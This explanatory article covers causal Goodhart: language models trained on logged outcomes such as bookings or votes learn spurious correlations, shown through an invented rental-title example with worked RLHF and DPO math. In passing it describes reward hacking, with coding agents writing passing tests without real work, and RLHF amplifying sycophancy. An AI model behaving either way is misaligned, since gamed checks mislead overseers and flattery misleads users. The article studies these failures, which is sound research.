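# Causal Goodhart: how language models trained on past outcomes learn spurious correlations

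## Goodhart's law and training on past outcomes

Causal Goodhart is a failure of optimisation in which a measurable proxy for a goal correlates with that goal in past data, but raising the proxy does not advance the goal. Language models can fail this way when developers train them on records of how earlier texts performed, such as clicks, votes, bookings or ratings.

Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, imagines a model that writes titles for listings on the rental site Airbnb. The company wants more reservations, and it has a long log of old titles with the number of reservations each listing received. Listings with "affordable" in the title did better because owners of cheap places are the ones who use the word, and cheap places fill up largely regardless of their titles. A model trained on the log may still learn that the word itself brings in reservations.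 When asked for a title for a luxury riverside property, it offers "Affordable log chalet – perfect for solo travelers". The log is accurate, but it doesn't show how the same property would have done under another title.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who joined the Bank of England in 1968. As Goodhart recalled in *Whither Now?* (1997), the Bank asked him to find out whether incomes and interest rates could predict how much money the public would want to hold. The results, published in 1970, suggested a fairly stable relationship, which would let the Bank control the money supply through interest rates alone. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending in 1971. Within two years, the broad money supply was growing far faster than the estimated equation predicted. Goodhart attributed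 much of this to the policy change itself, which had encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering higher interest. He also noticed that similar equations were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failure was nearly always in the equation for the measure of money that the central bank had chosen to watch.

Goodhart turned this observation into a footnote in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography lists the paper as the first to refer to what became Goodhart's law. Goodhart later called the footnote jocular and found it slightly odd to owe his public reputation to it. People now apply the law to almost any proxy that stops tracking its goal once someone optimises it.

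Goodhart's sentence leaves open why the regularity collapses. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in AI alignment, proposed at least four mechanisms. His summary for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, appears in MIRI's *New paper*. It writes V for the goal and U for the proxy, and takes its examples from basketball:

- *Regressional*: U equals V plus noise, so whoever picks the highest U also picks a lot of noise. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not match the best player, who stood 6 feet 3 inches.
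- *Extremal*: at extreme values of U the world may differ from the one in which U and V went together. The tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- *Causal*: U and V are correlated, but U does not cause V, so changing U may leave V where it was. Someone who wants to be taller notices that good players are tall and takes up basketball.
- *Adversarial*: optimising U gives other people a reason to tie their own goals to it. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

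### The causal variant in full

Two arrangements can produce the causal variant. In one of them, U and V share a common cause C. A minimal version is

$$U = C + e_U, \qquad V = C + e_V,$$

where the two error terms are independent of C and of each other. In past data a high U is a sign of a high C, and therefore of a high V. Now suppose that someone sets U to a chosen value $u$ by some route that does not go through C. This overrides the first equation and leaves the second as it was. In the notation of causal inference, where $do(U=u)$ means that somebody set U to $u$, the conditional average $E[V \mid U=u]$ rises with $u$, while $E[V \mid do(U=u)] = E[V]$ for every $u$. However high U goes, V stays put.

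The rental listings fit this pattern. V is the number of reservations, C is a low price, and U is a title's score for resembling the titles of successful listings. Adding "affordable" to the title raises the score without lowering the price.

In the other arrangement, the causal arrow is reversed, so V causes U. Height makes people better at basketball, but practising the game does not make them taller. A rental site could have the same problem if owners added "guest favourite" to their titles after a full season. The phrase would then be common among successful listings because their success led owners to add it, and that link would not help a new listing that used the phrase.

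*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes selecting among existing cases from intervening to change one. Selection is enough to produce the regressional and extremal effects, but the causal effect requires an intervention. Someone who searches an archive for listings that filled up can use the word "affordable" as a clue, because the low prices come with the word. A model that writes a title for a given house intervenes every time. It also does worse than an optimiser that faces only regressional Goodhart. If the proxy's only flaw is noise, a higher U still brings a higher V on average, though V rises by less than U does, whereas a purely causal failure brings no gain in V.

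### How the term narrowed

Manheim and Garrabrant intended their categories to apply to any metric used by any "regulator", whether an official, a teacher or a machine-learning system. They also broadened the causal category to include every case in which the regulator's own action breaks the link between metric and goal. For example, a power company that builds enough windmills will slow the wind, making its model's predictions wrong even if they were correct at first.

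They list three kinds of intervention. The regulator may act on a shared cause, as when a teacher drills general test-taking skill, which weakens the correlation between two tests. It may set a variable that lies between the goal and the metric. Or it may set the metric directly, as when a teacher changes the grades. They call this last one metric manipulation, and the title with "affordable" in it is an example.

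Manheim's *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018) argues that the causal kind is more dangerous than the regressional and extremal kinds. In his view, caution, such as limited optimisation or outside checks before moving into unfamiliar territory, can contain the effects of selection. A causal mistake is harder to guard against, because any estimate of an action's side effects rests on the same faulty causal model used to choose the action. Manheim expected such errors to appear when developers fully deployed more advanced systems rather than in earlier tests, because test domains are usually very well specified. He thought the systems in use in 2018 mostly avoided the problem because people used their own causal knowledge to choose which actions a system could take.

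Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applied the idea to reward models, which are trained to predict how good a text is. Suppose that informative answers tend to be both long and good. A reward model may then use length as a sign of quality, and optimising against it will yield longer answers that are no better. They treated causal Goodhart as a generalisation of the regressional kind and expected the two to look alike in their experiments, so their results cannot be used to distinguish them. Some papers still use the term broadly. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies it to coding agents that write unit tests, because tests tend to accompany careful work but an agent can produce passing tests without that work.

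Loghmani uses the term more narrowly. Earlier studies of over-optimised rewards mostly took their labels from human judges, who may be wrong or easy to please. Loghmani looks at rewards based on observational outcomes, meaning results recorded in ordinary use, and describes this signal as "observationally valid but causally flawed". The count of clicks or reservations can be accurate, but it is a mistake to credit the text with a result that something else caused.

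### Records and experiments

In an observational record, nobody assigned texts to readers at random. Owners chose titles to suit what they had to rent, and travellers chose which listings to open. Price is a confounder because it influences both which text appears and how well that text does. It creates a spurious correlation between "affordable" and bookings, since the word did not cause the bookings.

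Readers can also be a source of confounding. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) considers a developer who uses reader ratings to train a model not to produce hate speech. People who use hate speech are more likely to seek out hateful posts and to rate them highly. Some hateful posts therefore have high scores in the data, and the model may still produce some hate speech after training.

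A randomised experiment removes this problem by assigning at random what each person sees. In an A/B test, its usual commercial form, the site takes one house and shows title A to some visitors and title B to others. Both groups see the same price, and the season, the visitors' budgets and everything else are the same on average. If A brings more reservations than B, by more than chance would produce, the title caused the difference.

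Lin and colleagues use potential outcomes to state the difference. $Y_i(x)$ is the response that reader $i$ would give to text $x$, whether or not they saw it. A record gives $E[Y \mid X=x]$, the average response of the people who happened to read $x$. The developer wants $g(x) = E[Y(x)]$, the average if everyone had read it. When texts are assigned at random, the two averages are equal, because the people who receive $x$ are a representative sample of all readers. In a record they can differ by any amount, and more data of the same kind will not remove the difference.

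By this standard, some ordinary datasets count as experiments. Lin and colleagues include crowdsourced ratings because the platform assigns texts to annotators at random. Loghmani points out that people who label texts or answer surveys do so in an artificial setting, which can itself bias their answers. Even a good A/B test can show that title A beat title B without showing which word made the difference. Manheim noted more generally that randomised trials do not reveal the full causal structure unless they test every combination of factors.

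### How a recorded outcome reaches the model

Developers usually start with a model already trained on a large body of general text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it further to imitate examples, such as old titles or old forum answers. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that in this step a model can learn to reproduce prepared answers without learning which answers are good.

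Outcomes can supply that ranking. One common method begins with a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a text $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. Developers often train it on pairs in which one text, $y_w$, did better than another, $y_l$, by minimising

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over all pairs, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the better text scores two points higher, it drops to 0.13. Where the record holds a single figure for each text, such as a click-through rate (CTR, clicks divided by the number of times an item was shown), developers can train the reward model to predict the figure itself.

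Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model writes texts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring texts more likely. Left alone, this can carry the model a long way from sensible prose, so developers subtract a penalty and maximise the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The KL divergence measures how far apart they are. It is the average, over texts that $\pi_\theta$ writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each text's probability under $\pi_\theta$ to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A title that has become ten times as likely contributes about 2.3 to that average. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes such changes, so a small β permits large ones.

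This loop takes a lot of computing, since every step needs fresh texts and fresh scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Training lowers this loss by making the better text likelier, relative to the starting model, than the worse one.

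Neither method has a term that depends on why $y_w$ did better. The update is the same whether it won because the house was cheap or because of its wording. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues) shows that DPO inherits bias from confounders such as topic, style and users' goals.

### Why developers use past outcomes

A developer would therefore prefer experiments, but they are expensive. Loghmani lists engineering work, logistics and the opportunity cost of showing people a version that may do worse. A later abstract of *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* adds ethical difficulties and mentions messages meant to keep patients on their medication.

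Logs, by contrast, accumulate automatically. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) starts from 636 million engagement events by 2.5 million users. Filtering and balancing reduce these to 435,000 samples, which are used to build a simulator of user reactions that can supply rewards. *GenPage* (2026), which describes a Netflix model that composes homepages, states that language models often lack good labelled data, while recommender systems have abundant user feedback. Public data are similarly unbalanced. Lin and colleagues searched the Hugging Face hub, a large online collection of datasets, and found thousands that paired single texts with outcomes but fewer than 50 that paired a preferred text with a rejected one.

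A large dataset can still be of poor quality, so some developers limit how much they rely on it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat model whose reward comes partly from models of real users' behaviour. The developers found these behavioural signals noisy even after heavy filtering, so they used them only as auxiliary rewards and gave the main role to a preference model, whose data they could curate.

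Researchers have used votes as preference data since at least 2021, when Askell, Bai and colleagues published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They wanted a preference model (their name for a reward model) that needed few expensive human comparisons, so they first trained it on public data. They made 5.8 million training pairs from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. An answer's score was $\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$, rounded to the nearest integer, plus one if the asker accepted it; answers with negative votes got −1. An accepted answer with seven upvotes thus scored 4 and counted as better than an unaccepted one with three upvotes, which scored 2. Another 1.1 million pairs came from Reddit comments, where the comment with more upvotes counted as better.

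Preference models that had gone through this stage did better on small sets of later comparisons, although the gain at 500 pairs appeared only in models above roughly a billion parameters. Training on this stage's pairs alone transferred poorly, and Askell and colleagues suspected that the model was picking up "trivial" features such as text length or the frequency of certain words. Results improved when they also trained the model to imitate the better text in each pair.

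In their design, training on votes was only the middle stage. They then fine-tuned the model on a smaller, more relevant set of comparisons, which could correct some of what it had learned from the votes. Loghmani later built a similar dataset from Stack Exchange to find out what happens without that last stage, when votes are the only preference data.

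## How a confounded reward changes what a model writes

Developers who train a reward model on recorded figures usually minimise its average squared error. For any candidate reward $r$, that error splits into two parts:

$$E\big[(Y-r(X))^2\big] = E\big[(Y-E[Y\mid X])^2\big] + E\big[(E[Y\mid X]-r(X))^2\big].$$

The first part is the same for every $r$, and the second is zero only if $r(x) = E[Y \mid X=x]$. A perfectly trained reward model therefore returns the average outcome among the people who happened to see $x$. A bigger network or a longer training run only brings the score closer to that average.

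Lin and colleagues write out the goal that a developer pursues by optimising such a score. If $P^f$ is the distribution of texts that a language model $f$ writes, training looks for the $f$ that maximises

$$E_{X\sim P^f}\big[E[Y\mid X]\big], \quad\text{whereas the developer wanted to maximise}\quad E_{X\sim P^f}\big[E[Y(X)]\big].$$

With $Y(x)$ defined as before, the two goals differ only in the inner average. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, show where that difference comes from, in a setting where someone learns one-step decisions from a log. With a text in place of their decision and $u$ for the confounder, the two averages are

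$$E[Y\mid X=x] = \sum_u E[Y\mid x,u]\,p(u\mid x), \qquad E[Y(x)] = \sum_u E[Y\mid x,u]\,p(u).$$

The average in the record differs from the causal average only in weighting each circumstance by how often that circumstance accompanied this text, rather than by how common it is overall.

### An invented rental site

The following figures are invented. A rental site has 500 cheap listings and 500 luxury ones, and its owners have chosen their own titles.

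| Listing | Titles with "affordable" | Booking rate with the word | Booking rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Luxury | 10% | 8% | 10% |

The word makes no difference to bookings for a cheap house and slightly reduces them for a luxury one, but in the log as a whole, titles with the word have a higher booking rate. The log holds 450 titles with the word, 400 for cheap houses and 50 for luxury ones, and these bring 120 + 4 = 124 bookings, a rate of 27.6%. The other 550 titles, 100 for cheap houses and 450 for luxury ones, bring 30 + 45 = 75 bookings, a rate of 13.6%. The word therefore appears to add 13.9 percentage points (calculated before rounding).

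The true effect is the difference in bookings between putting the word in all 1,000 titles and putting it in none. With the word in all of them, the cheap houses bring 150 bookings and the luxury ones 40, for a total of 190. With it in none, the total is 200, so on average the word lowers the booking rate by one percentage point. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here entirely because cheap houses make up 89% of the titles with the word and 18% of those without, but half of the site.

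A longer log would not correct the estimate. If each listing is treated as one chance of a booking, a typical 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 9 to 19 points with 1,000 listings, and from 13.4 to 14.4 with 100,000. More data narrows the interval around 13.9, but the true value is −1, which is outside both intervals.

Ramos (2026), in *Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding*, proves a general result of this kind. A hidden variable causes both the outcome and a series of recorded variables, which themselves have no effect on the outcome. An analyst tests these variables for association with the outcome and takes a significant result as evidence of a cause. As the sample grows, the probability of mistaking such a variable for a cause approaches one. Ramos stresses that the mistake does not come from careless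 testing. The association is real, so a second study would probably find it again. Recording more variables makes the problem worse by adding candidates for the same mistake. Text contains many such candidates. For example, "cosy" or "no frills" could mark a cheap house as well as "affordable" does.

A more sophisticated analysis of titles and bookings cannot show whether the word raises the booking rate either. On a hypothetical second site, price makes no difference and the word itself raises the booking rate from 13.6% to 27.6%. If neither site records prices, their logs look the same, even though owners should all use the word on the second site and should not use it on the first. Liao and colleagues point out that observed variables alone do not usually determine the causal effect. An analyst has to add assumptions about causes or find more data.

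### From a false gain to a changed model

Suppose the developer now trains a language model on the apparent gain. The model is not given the price when it writes titles, and at the start it uses "affordable" in 45% of them, the same share as the owners did. Training changes this share by an amount that depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty.

Fix the prompt and leave it out of the notation. Training chooses probabilities $\pi(y)$, which must sum to one, so as to maximise

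$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of the solution. Add a multiplier λ for the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

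Since β and λ are the same for every text, solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The new probability of a text is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived it in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

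In the example, the reward depends only on whether a title contains the word. Adding up the probabilities of all titles with the word, and of all titles without it, gives a rule for the odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\Delta/\beta},$$

where Δ is the difference in reward. The old odds are 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. With β = 0.05 and the apparent gain of 0.139, the multiplier is about 16, the odds rise to 13.2, and 93% of titles contain the word. With the true effect of −0.01 the multiplier is 0.82, and use of the word falls to 40%. Other values of β give the following shares:

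| β | Titles with the word, apparent reward | Titles with the word, true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 44% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 40% |
| 0.02 | 99.9% | 33% |

A stronger penalty makes the error harder to see, but no value of β corrects it. At β = 0.05, the average predicted booking rate rises from 19.9% to 26.6%, while the actual rate falls from 19.55% to 19.07%. The loss is small because the word "affordable" does little harm in this example. The developer would mainly notice that the booking rate hadn't risen by the predicted seven points, and that nearly every villa now had "affordable" in its title.

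Imitation would have had a smaller effect. Supervised fine-tuning on all the old titles teaches the model to write the word 45% of the time, as often as the owners did. (A model that isn't given the price will use the word equally often for cheap and luxury houses, which the owners did not do.) Loghmani found the same contrast between imitation and optimisation in models trained on forum answers. But the contrast holds only if the developer keeps all the examples, because choosing them by their outcome is already a mild form of optimisation. Of the 199 titles that led to a booking, 124 contain the word, so a model that imitates only those titles will use it 62% of the time.

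### Other rewards and other optimisers

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version of the odds rule. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Their concern is raters who like agreement, a different source of error from confounding, but the theorem covers any fixed reward and any feature that a text either has or lacks. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's texts that have the feature, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its texts with and without it. Then

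$$\text{change in the feature's share} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

A feature spreads if texts with it tend to score higher, whatever the cause. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the starting model almost never or almost always shows the feature, so moderate optimisation can spread a spurious phrase only if the starting model already uses it some of the time.

When a reward depends on many features at once, as real rewards do, the strength of optimisation can affect the direction of the change as well as its size. Under a strong penalty, the direction depends on which group has the higher average reward. Under a weak penalty, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores, and Shapira and colleagues show that a few rare texts with very high scores can reverse the direction. A small trial run at a large β may therefore be a poor guide to a longer run at a small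 β. The formula describes an ideal optimum, which practical algorithms approximate only when they run close to convergence and the model is flexible enough.

Some developers use best-of-N, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model writes N drafts, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward score. If the score depends only on "affordable", four drafts are enough to put the word in 91% of titles, since it is missing only when all four drafts lack it. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the drafts, so an apparent gain of 0.1 points from the word would do as much damage here as one of 13.9 points.

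DPO has the same problem. Suppose each pair contains one listing with the word and one without, and we keep only pairs where travellers booked exactly one listing, which counts as the winner. The listing with the word wins 71% of the pairs. Minimising the DPO loss then multiplies the odds of the word by $(0.71/0.29)^{1/\beta}$, and at β = 0.5 the word appears in about 83% of titles. This β is on a different scale, because pairs yield odds of winning rather than booking rates. If the word had been assigned to listings at random, listings with it would have won 48% of the pairs, and its use would have dropped to 42% of titles.

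### When the reward model includes the price

Past records can still be useful. Suppose that the site recorded prices and that the reward model takes both the title and the price as input. If the developer fits it correctly, it predicts 30% for a cheap house under either title. For a luxury house, it predicts 8% with "affordable" in the title and 10% without it. A language model that also receives the price will keep "affordable" in 80% of cheap titles and, at β = 0.05, reduce it from 10% to 7% of luxury titles. If the language model does not receive the price, each of its titles is equally likely to be for a cheap house or a luxury one. The average reward is then 19% with the word and 20% without it. This difference is the true effect, and use of the word falls to 40%, as before.

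Adding a column to the data is not enough for a correct fit, though. Suppose the site has only a rough "cheap" or "luxury" label for each listing, and the label is wrong at random for one listing in five. Comparing titles within each label and averaging the results still leaves an apparent gain of 10.8 points. The label removes only about a fifth of the error, because many of the houses marked "luxury" are actually cheap, and those are the ones likely to have "affordable" in the title.

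The danger therefore comes from confounders that nobody recorded, that the developer left out of the reward model, or that the reward model represents badly. Lin and colleagues agree that a model of outcomes can learn the causal relationship if its data include every confounder and it accounts for them properly. Their estimators also use randomised data, partly because, they say, developers working with text rarely know every confounder.

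### What the records must satisfy

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith et al., 2021) gives three conditions under which records identify a causal effect. Let $T$ be 1 if a title contains the word and 0 otherwise, and let $C$ be the recorded confounders.

- *Consistency*: the outcome on record is the one that the listing would have had if someone had assigned it the title it actually carried, so $Y = Y(t)$ whenever $T = t$.
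- *No unmeasured confounding*: among listings with the same $C$, the presence of the word is unrelated to how well the listing would do with it or without it, so $Y(t)$ is independent of $T$ given $C$.
- *Overlap*: for every value of $C$, some listings have the word and some lack it, so $0 < \Pr(T=1 \mid C=c) < 1$.

The proof applies them one at a time:

$$E[Y(t)] = E_C\big[E[Y(t)\mid C]\big] = E_C\big[E[Y(t)\mid C, T=t]\big] = E_C\big[E[Y\mid C, T=t]\big].$$

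The first equality only splits the average into two stages. The second holds because there is no unmeasured confounding, and the third because of consistency. Overlap ensures that there are listings to average over. The last expression contains only recorded quantities. For the invented site, it equals half of 30% plus half of 8%, or the 19% found above.

Consistency can fail if one person's outcome depends on what others receive. On a rental site, a listing's title may draw bookings away from a neighbour's listing, and "affordable" may stop attracting anyone once every listing has it. This problem is not specific to text, and Feder and colleagues point out that even a randomised experiment does not guarantee consistency. Text causes more problems for the other two conditions.

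Unmeasured confounding is hard to rule out partly because the features of a text occur together. Feder and colleagues consider a forum that wants to know whether second-person pronouns lead readers to report a post as offensive. Posts that address the reader may also be less polite, so an analyst would have to measure politeness, and every other such property, separately from the pronouns. Readers also differ in their politics and tastes. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) count user-specific factors among the persistent sources of confounding in the preference data that developers use for reward models. No test on the records can show that an analyst has found all the confounders.

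Adjusting for the whole text can capture more confounders, but every variable added to $C$ makes overlap harder to satisfy. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (Zhang and Cai, 2025) uses nurses' and doctors' notes from intensive care. These notes mention a patient's confusion or a clinician's doubts about a diagnosis, which may affect both the treatment and the outcome but are missing from the structured part of the record.

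D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) quantify this trade-off in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. Many estimators need strict overlap, meaning that the probability of treatment always stays between some η and 1 − η. If η is 0.1, no classifier can use the covariates to predict who received the treatment with more than 90% accuracy. With rich text, a classifier can often exceed that accuracy. They also show that, as long as the covariates are not too strongly correlated, strict overlap limits the average difference between treated and untreated groups, and this limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of covariates. Going from 100 covariates to 10,000 cuts the permitted difference to a tenth.

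When the feature being studied is part of the text, adjusting for the whole text removes overlap. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, ask whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. Holding every word of an email fixed also fixes its politeness, which leaves no rude version to compare. They instead train a network to predict the reply time under each tone, then adjust for those two predictions rather than the full text. The predictions retain the information relevant to reply time without the information that only reveals the tone. In their tests, this reduced bias substantially compared with a method that modelled only the outcome. The method assumes that the text contains all the common causes of tone and reply time. The equivalent assumption fails for a rental title that doesn't mention the price.

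Overlap can also fail in the analysis even when it holds in reality. Zhang and Cai simulated a treatment that depended on one hidden factor, with plenty of treated and untreated cases at every level. They then replaced the factor with a large set of sparse, word-like features that reflected it. The estimated probabilities of treatment clustered near 0 and 1, and more so as the number of features grew. Estimates that weight cases by these probabilities then depend on a few exceptional cases.

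Lin and colleagues are less worried about overlap. They require only that every text the trained model can write could also have appeared in the data, and they expect this to hold in practice because developers usually begin by fine-tuning on texts of the same kind. That is reasonable for the randomised data they have in mind, where any reader may receive any text. In a log, overlap also depends on which texts were paired with which circumstances. A site may have thousands of titles containing "affordable" but none for a riverside villa. The language model can still write such a title for the villa, and the reward model will have to score it from the outcomes for cheap houses.

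## Which failures are causal and which are not

A reward model that scores a villa's title from the bookings of cheap houses makes an error about price, which is not part of the text. Two other faults can also teach a language model to write phrases that don't help. People often call all three faults "spurious" rewards.

- *Confounding* is the fault of the invented rental site. Price has one causal arrow to the title and another to the bookings. The arrow from the title to the bookings is missing, or much weaker than the log suggests.
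- *Misattribution* happens inside the text. Suppose that readers like complete answers, and that complete answers tend to be long. Completeness has an arrow to the rating and length has none, but a reward model may credit length and so favour padding.
- A *wrong target* involves no mistake about what caused the outcome. A misleading headline really does bring in clicks, and flattery really does earn high ratings. The arrow from text to outcome is sound, but the developer wanted something else, such as readers who are glad they opened the article.

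A little algebra shows how the three combine. Let $G(x)$ be how much of the real goal text $x$ would bring about, measured on the same scale as the outcome $Y$. For a headline, $Y$ could count the visitors who click, and $G$ those who click and are glad they did. The error in a reward score is then the sum of three gaps:

$$r(x)-E[G(x)] = \big(r(x)-E[Y\mid X=x]\big) + \big(E[Y\mid X=x]-E[Y(x)]\big) + \big(E[Y(x)]-E[G(x)]\big).$$

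The first gap includes misattribution and every other estimation error. The second is confounding, and the third is the wrong target. A gap that is the same for every text does no harm, because it doesn't change which text scores highest. More data of the same kind can shrink only the first gap, and only if the data include texts that have some of the correlated features but not others.

### A test that tells them apart

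A developer can start to find out why a feature of text goes with good outcomes by assigning whole texts at random, as in an A/B test of two titles for the same house. Showing existing listings to random visitors would not be enough, because each title would still appear with the same house and price. If the feature's advantage disappears when the texts are randomly assigned, the original correlation was due to confounding.

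Random assignment doesn't change the wording of the texts, so it doesn't prevent misattribution. Suppose that 80% of titles with "affordable" also mention a nearby station, but only 20% of titles without it do. Mentioning the station adds five points to the booking rate, and "affordable" adds nothing. Even in a flawless A/B test, titles with "affordable" will have a booking rate 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points higher. That result is correct for the titles as wholes, but a model that adds only the word "affordable" will gain nothing. The developer can discover this by varying the two features independently, with equal numbers of titles that have both, only "affordable", only the station, or neither.

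Neither experiment reveals a wrong target. Suppose 5% of visitors click on a plain headline and 80% of those are satisfied, while 8% click on a misleading headline and 40% of those are satisfied. The misleading headline's click rate is three percentage points higher, however carefully the developer isolates the misleading words. But it satisfies only 3.2% of all visitors, compared with 4% for the plain one. The developer has to measure satisfaction as well as clicks to see the loss.

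The table shows the apparent gain from each feature in percentage points, assuming that the records in the last two rows contain no confounding.

| Feature | In past records | Whole texts assigned at random | Only this feature varied | Effect on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Affordable", common for cheap houses | +13.9 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| "Affordable", common beside "station" | +3 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
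| Misleading headline | +3 | +3 | +3 | −0.8 |

Varying features independently soon becomes expensive. Two features need four versions of a text, and ten need 1,024. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose a more selective approach, in which a language model writes two answers to the same prompt that differ in a single feature, and the developer concentrates on the cases where the reward model is least certain. Pairs like these estimate the average marginal component effect of a feature $k$:

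$$\mathrm{AMCE}_k = \int E\big[L \mid Z_k=1,\ Z'_k=0,\ Z_{-k}=Z'_{-k}=z\big]\,m(z)\,dz.$$

Here $Z$ and $Z'$ are the features of the two answers, $Z_{-k}$ stands for all features except $k$, and $L$ is 1 if the reader prefers the first answer. The formula gives the share of readers who prefer an answer with feature $k$ to an otherwise matching answer without it. The analyst has to choose the weights $m(z)$, which set the mix of other features to average over. This choice can matter a great deal. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the best length is shorter for a summary than for creative writing, so the same cut could improve one and spoil the other. Their approach also needs a language model that can change one feature without changing the others.

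### Misattribution in an experiment

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much damage correlated features can do. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts and answers with scores from 0 to 5 for several qualities, and computed the winner of each pair of answers from a formula of their own:

$$r = \tfrac14\,(\text{truthfulness}) + \tfrac34\,(\text{instruction-following}).$$

This design isolates misattribution. A formula picked every winner, so readers' circumstances could not affect the result, and the outcome was defined to be the goal.

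They built four training sets of 15,000 answer pairs. For each pair, they subtracted one answer's truthfulness and instruction-following scores from the other's. They set the correlation between these two differences at 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, with a different value for each set. They trained the reward model without the scores, using only which answer won and each answer's embedding, a list of numbers that the language model Llama-3-8B computes from the text.

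One test used new pairs with the same correlation as the training set. The other used only pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, which gave a correlation of about −0.8. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
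| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell by 1.7 points on similar pairs and by 6.7 points on reversed ones, where guessing would score 50%. A developer who checked the reward model only on ordinary held-out data would have missed most of the decline. The correlation explains only part of the difference between the two columns. Accuracy was already 4.8 points lower on reversed pairs when the training correlation was zero, probably because the two qualities partly cancel and leave the answers close in total reward. Raising the correlation to 0.9 widened that gap to 9.8 points. The two qualities have a correlation of 0.63 across all of UltraFeedback, so the 0.6 row is close to what a developer would get by using the dataset without changing it.

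The reason lies in which pairs carry information about the weights. If one answer is better on both qualities, any positive weights will pick it. Now suppose that answer A is one point more truthful and answer B is one point better at following instructions. The true reward favours B by half a point, equal weights give a tie, and a model with the two weights swapped would choose A. Only pairs like this can correct the weights. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the share of such pairs is

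$$\tfrac12 - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi},$$

where ρ is the correlation. That is 50% at ρ = 0 and about 14% at ρ = 0.9, or roughly 2,150 pairs out of 15,000 instead of 7,500.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore call the decline a statistical problem rather than a failure of identifiability. With enough data, even the 14% of pairs that break the correlation would be enough to learn the right weights. If the correlation were perfect, no such pairs would exist and more data could not help, just as it cannot help when an unrecorded price is the confounder.

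Both qualities in the experiment really did raise the reward, so the reward model could misjudge only their relative weight. A feature with no effect, such as padding, would leave more room for error. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested only the reward model, so their figures do not show how much a language model trained on its scores would change its writing. They note that most work on robust reward models deals with length or formatting, although any pair of correlated features can cause the problem.

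### What the term covers

Loghmani uses "causal Goodhart" narrowly, to mean only confounding. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses the term for at least two of the faults, since its length example is a case of misattribution.

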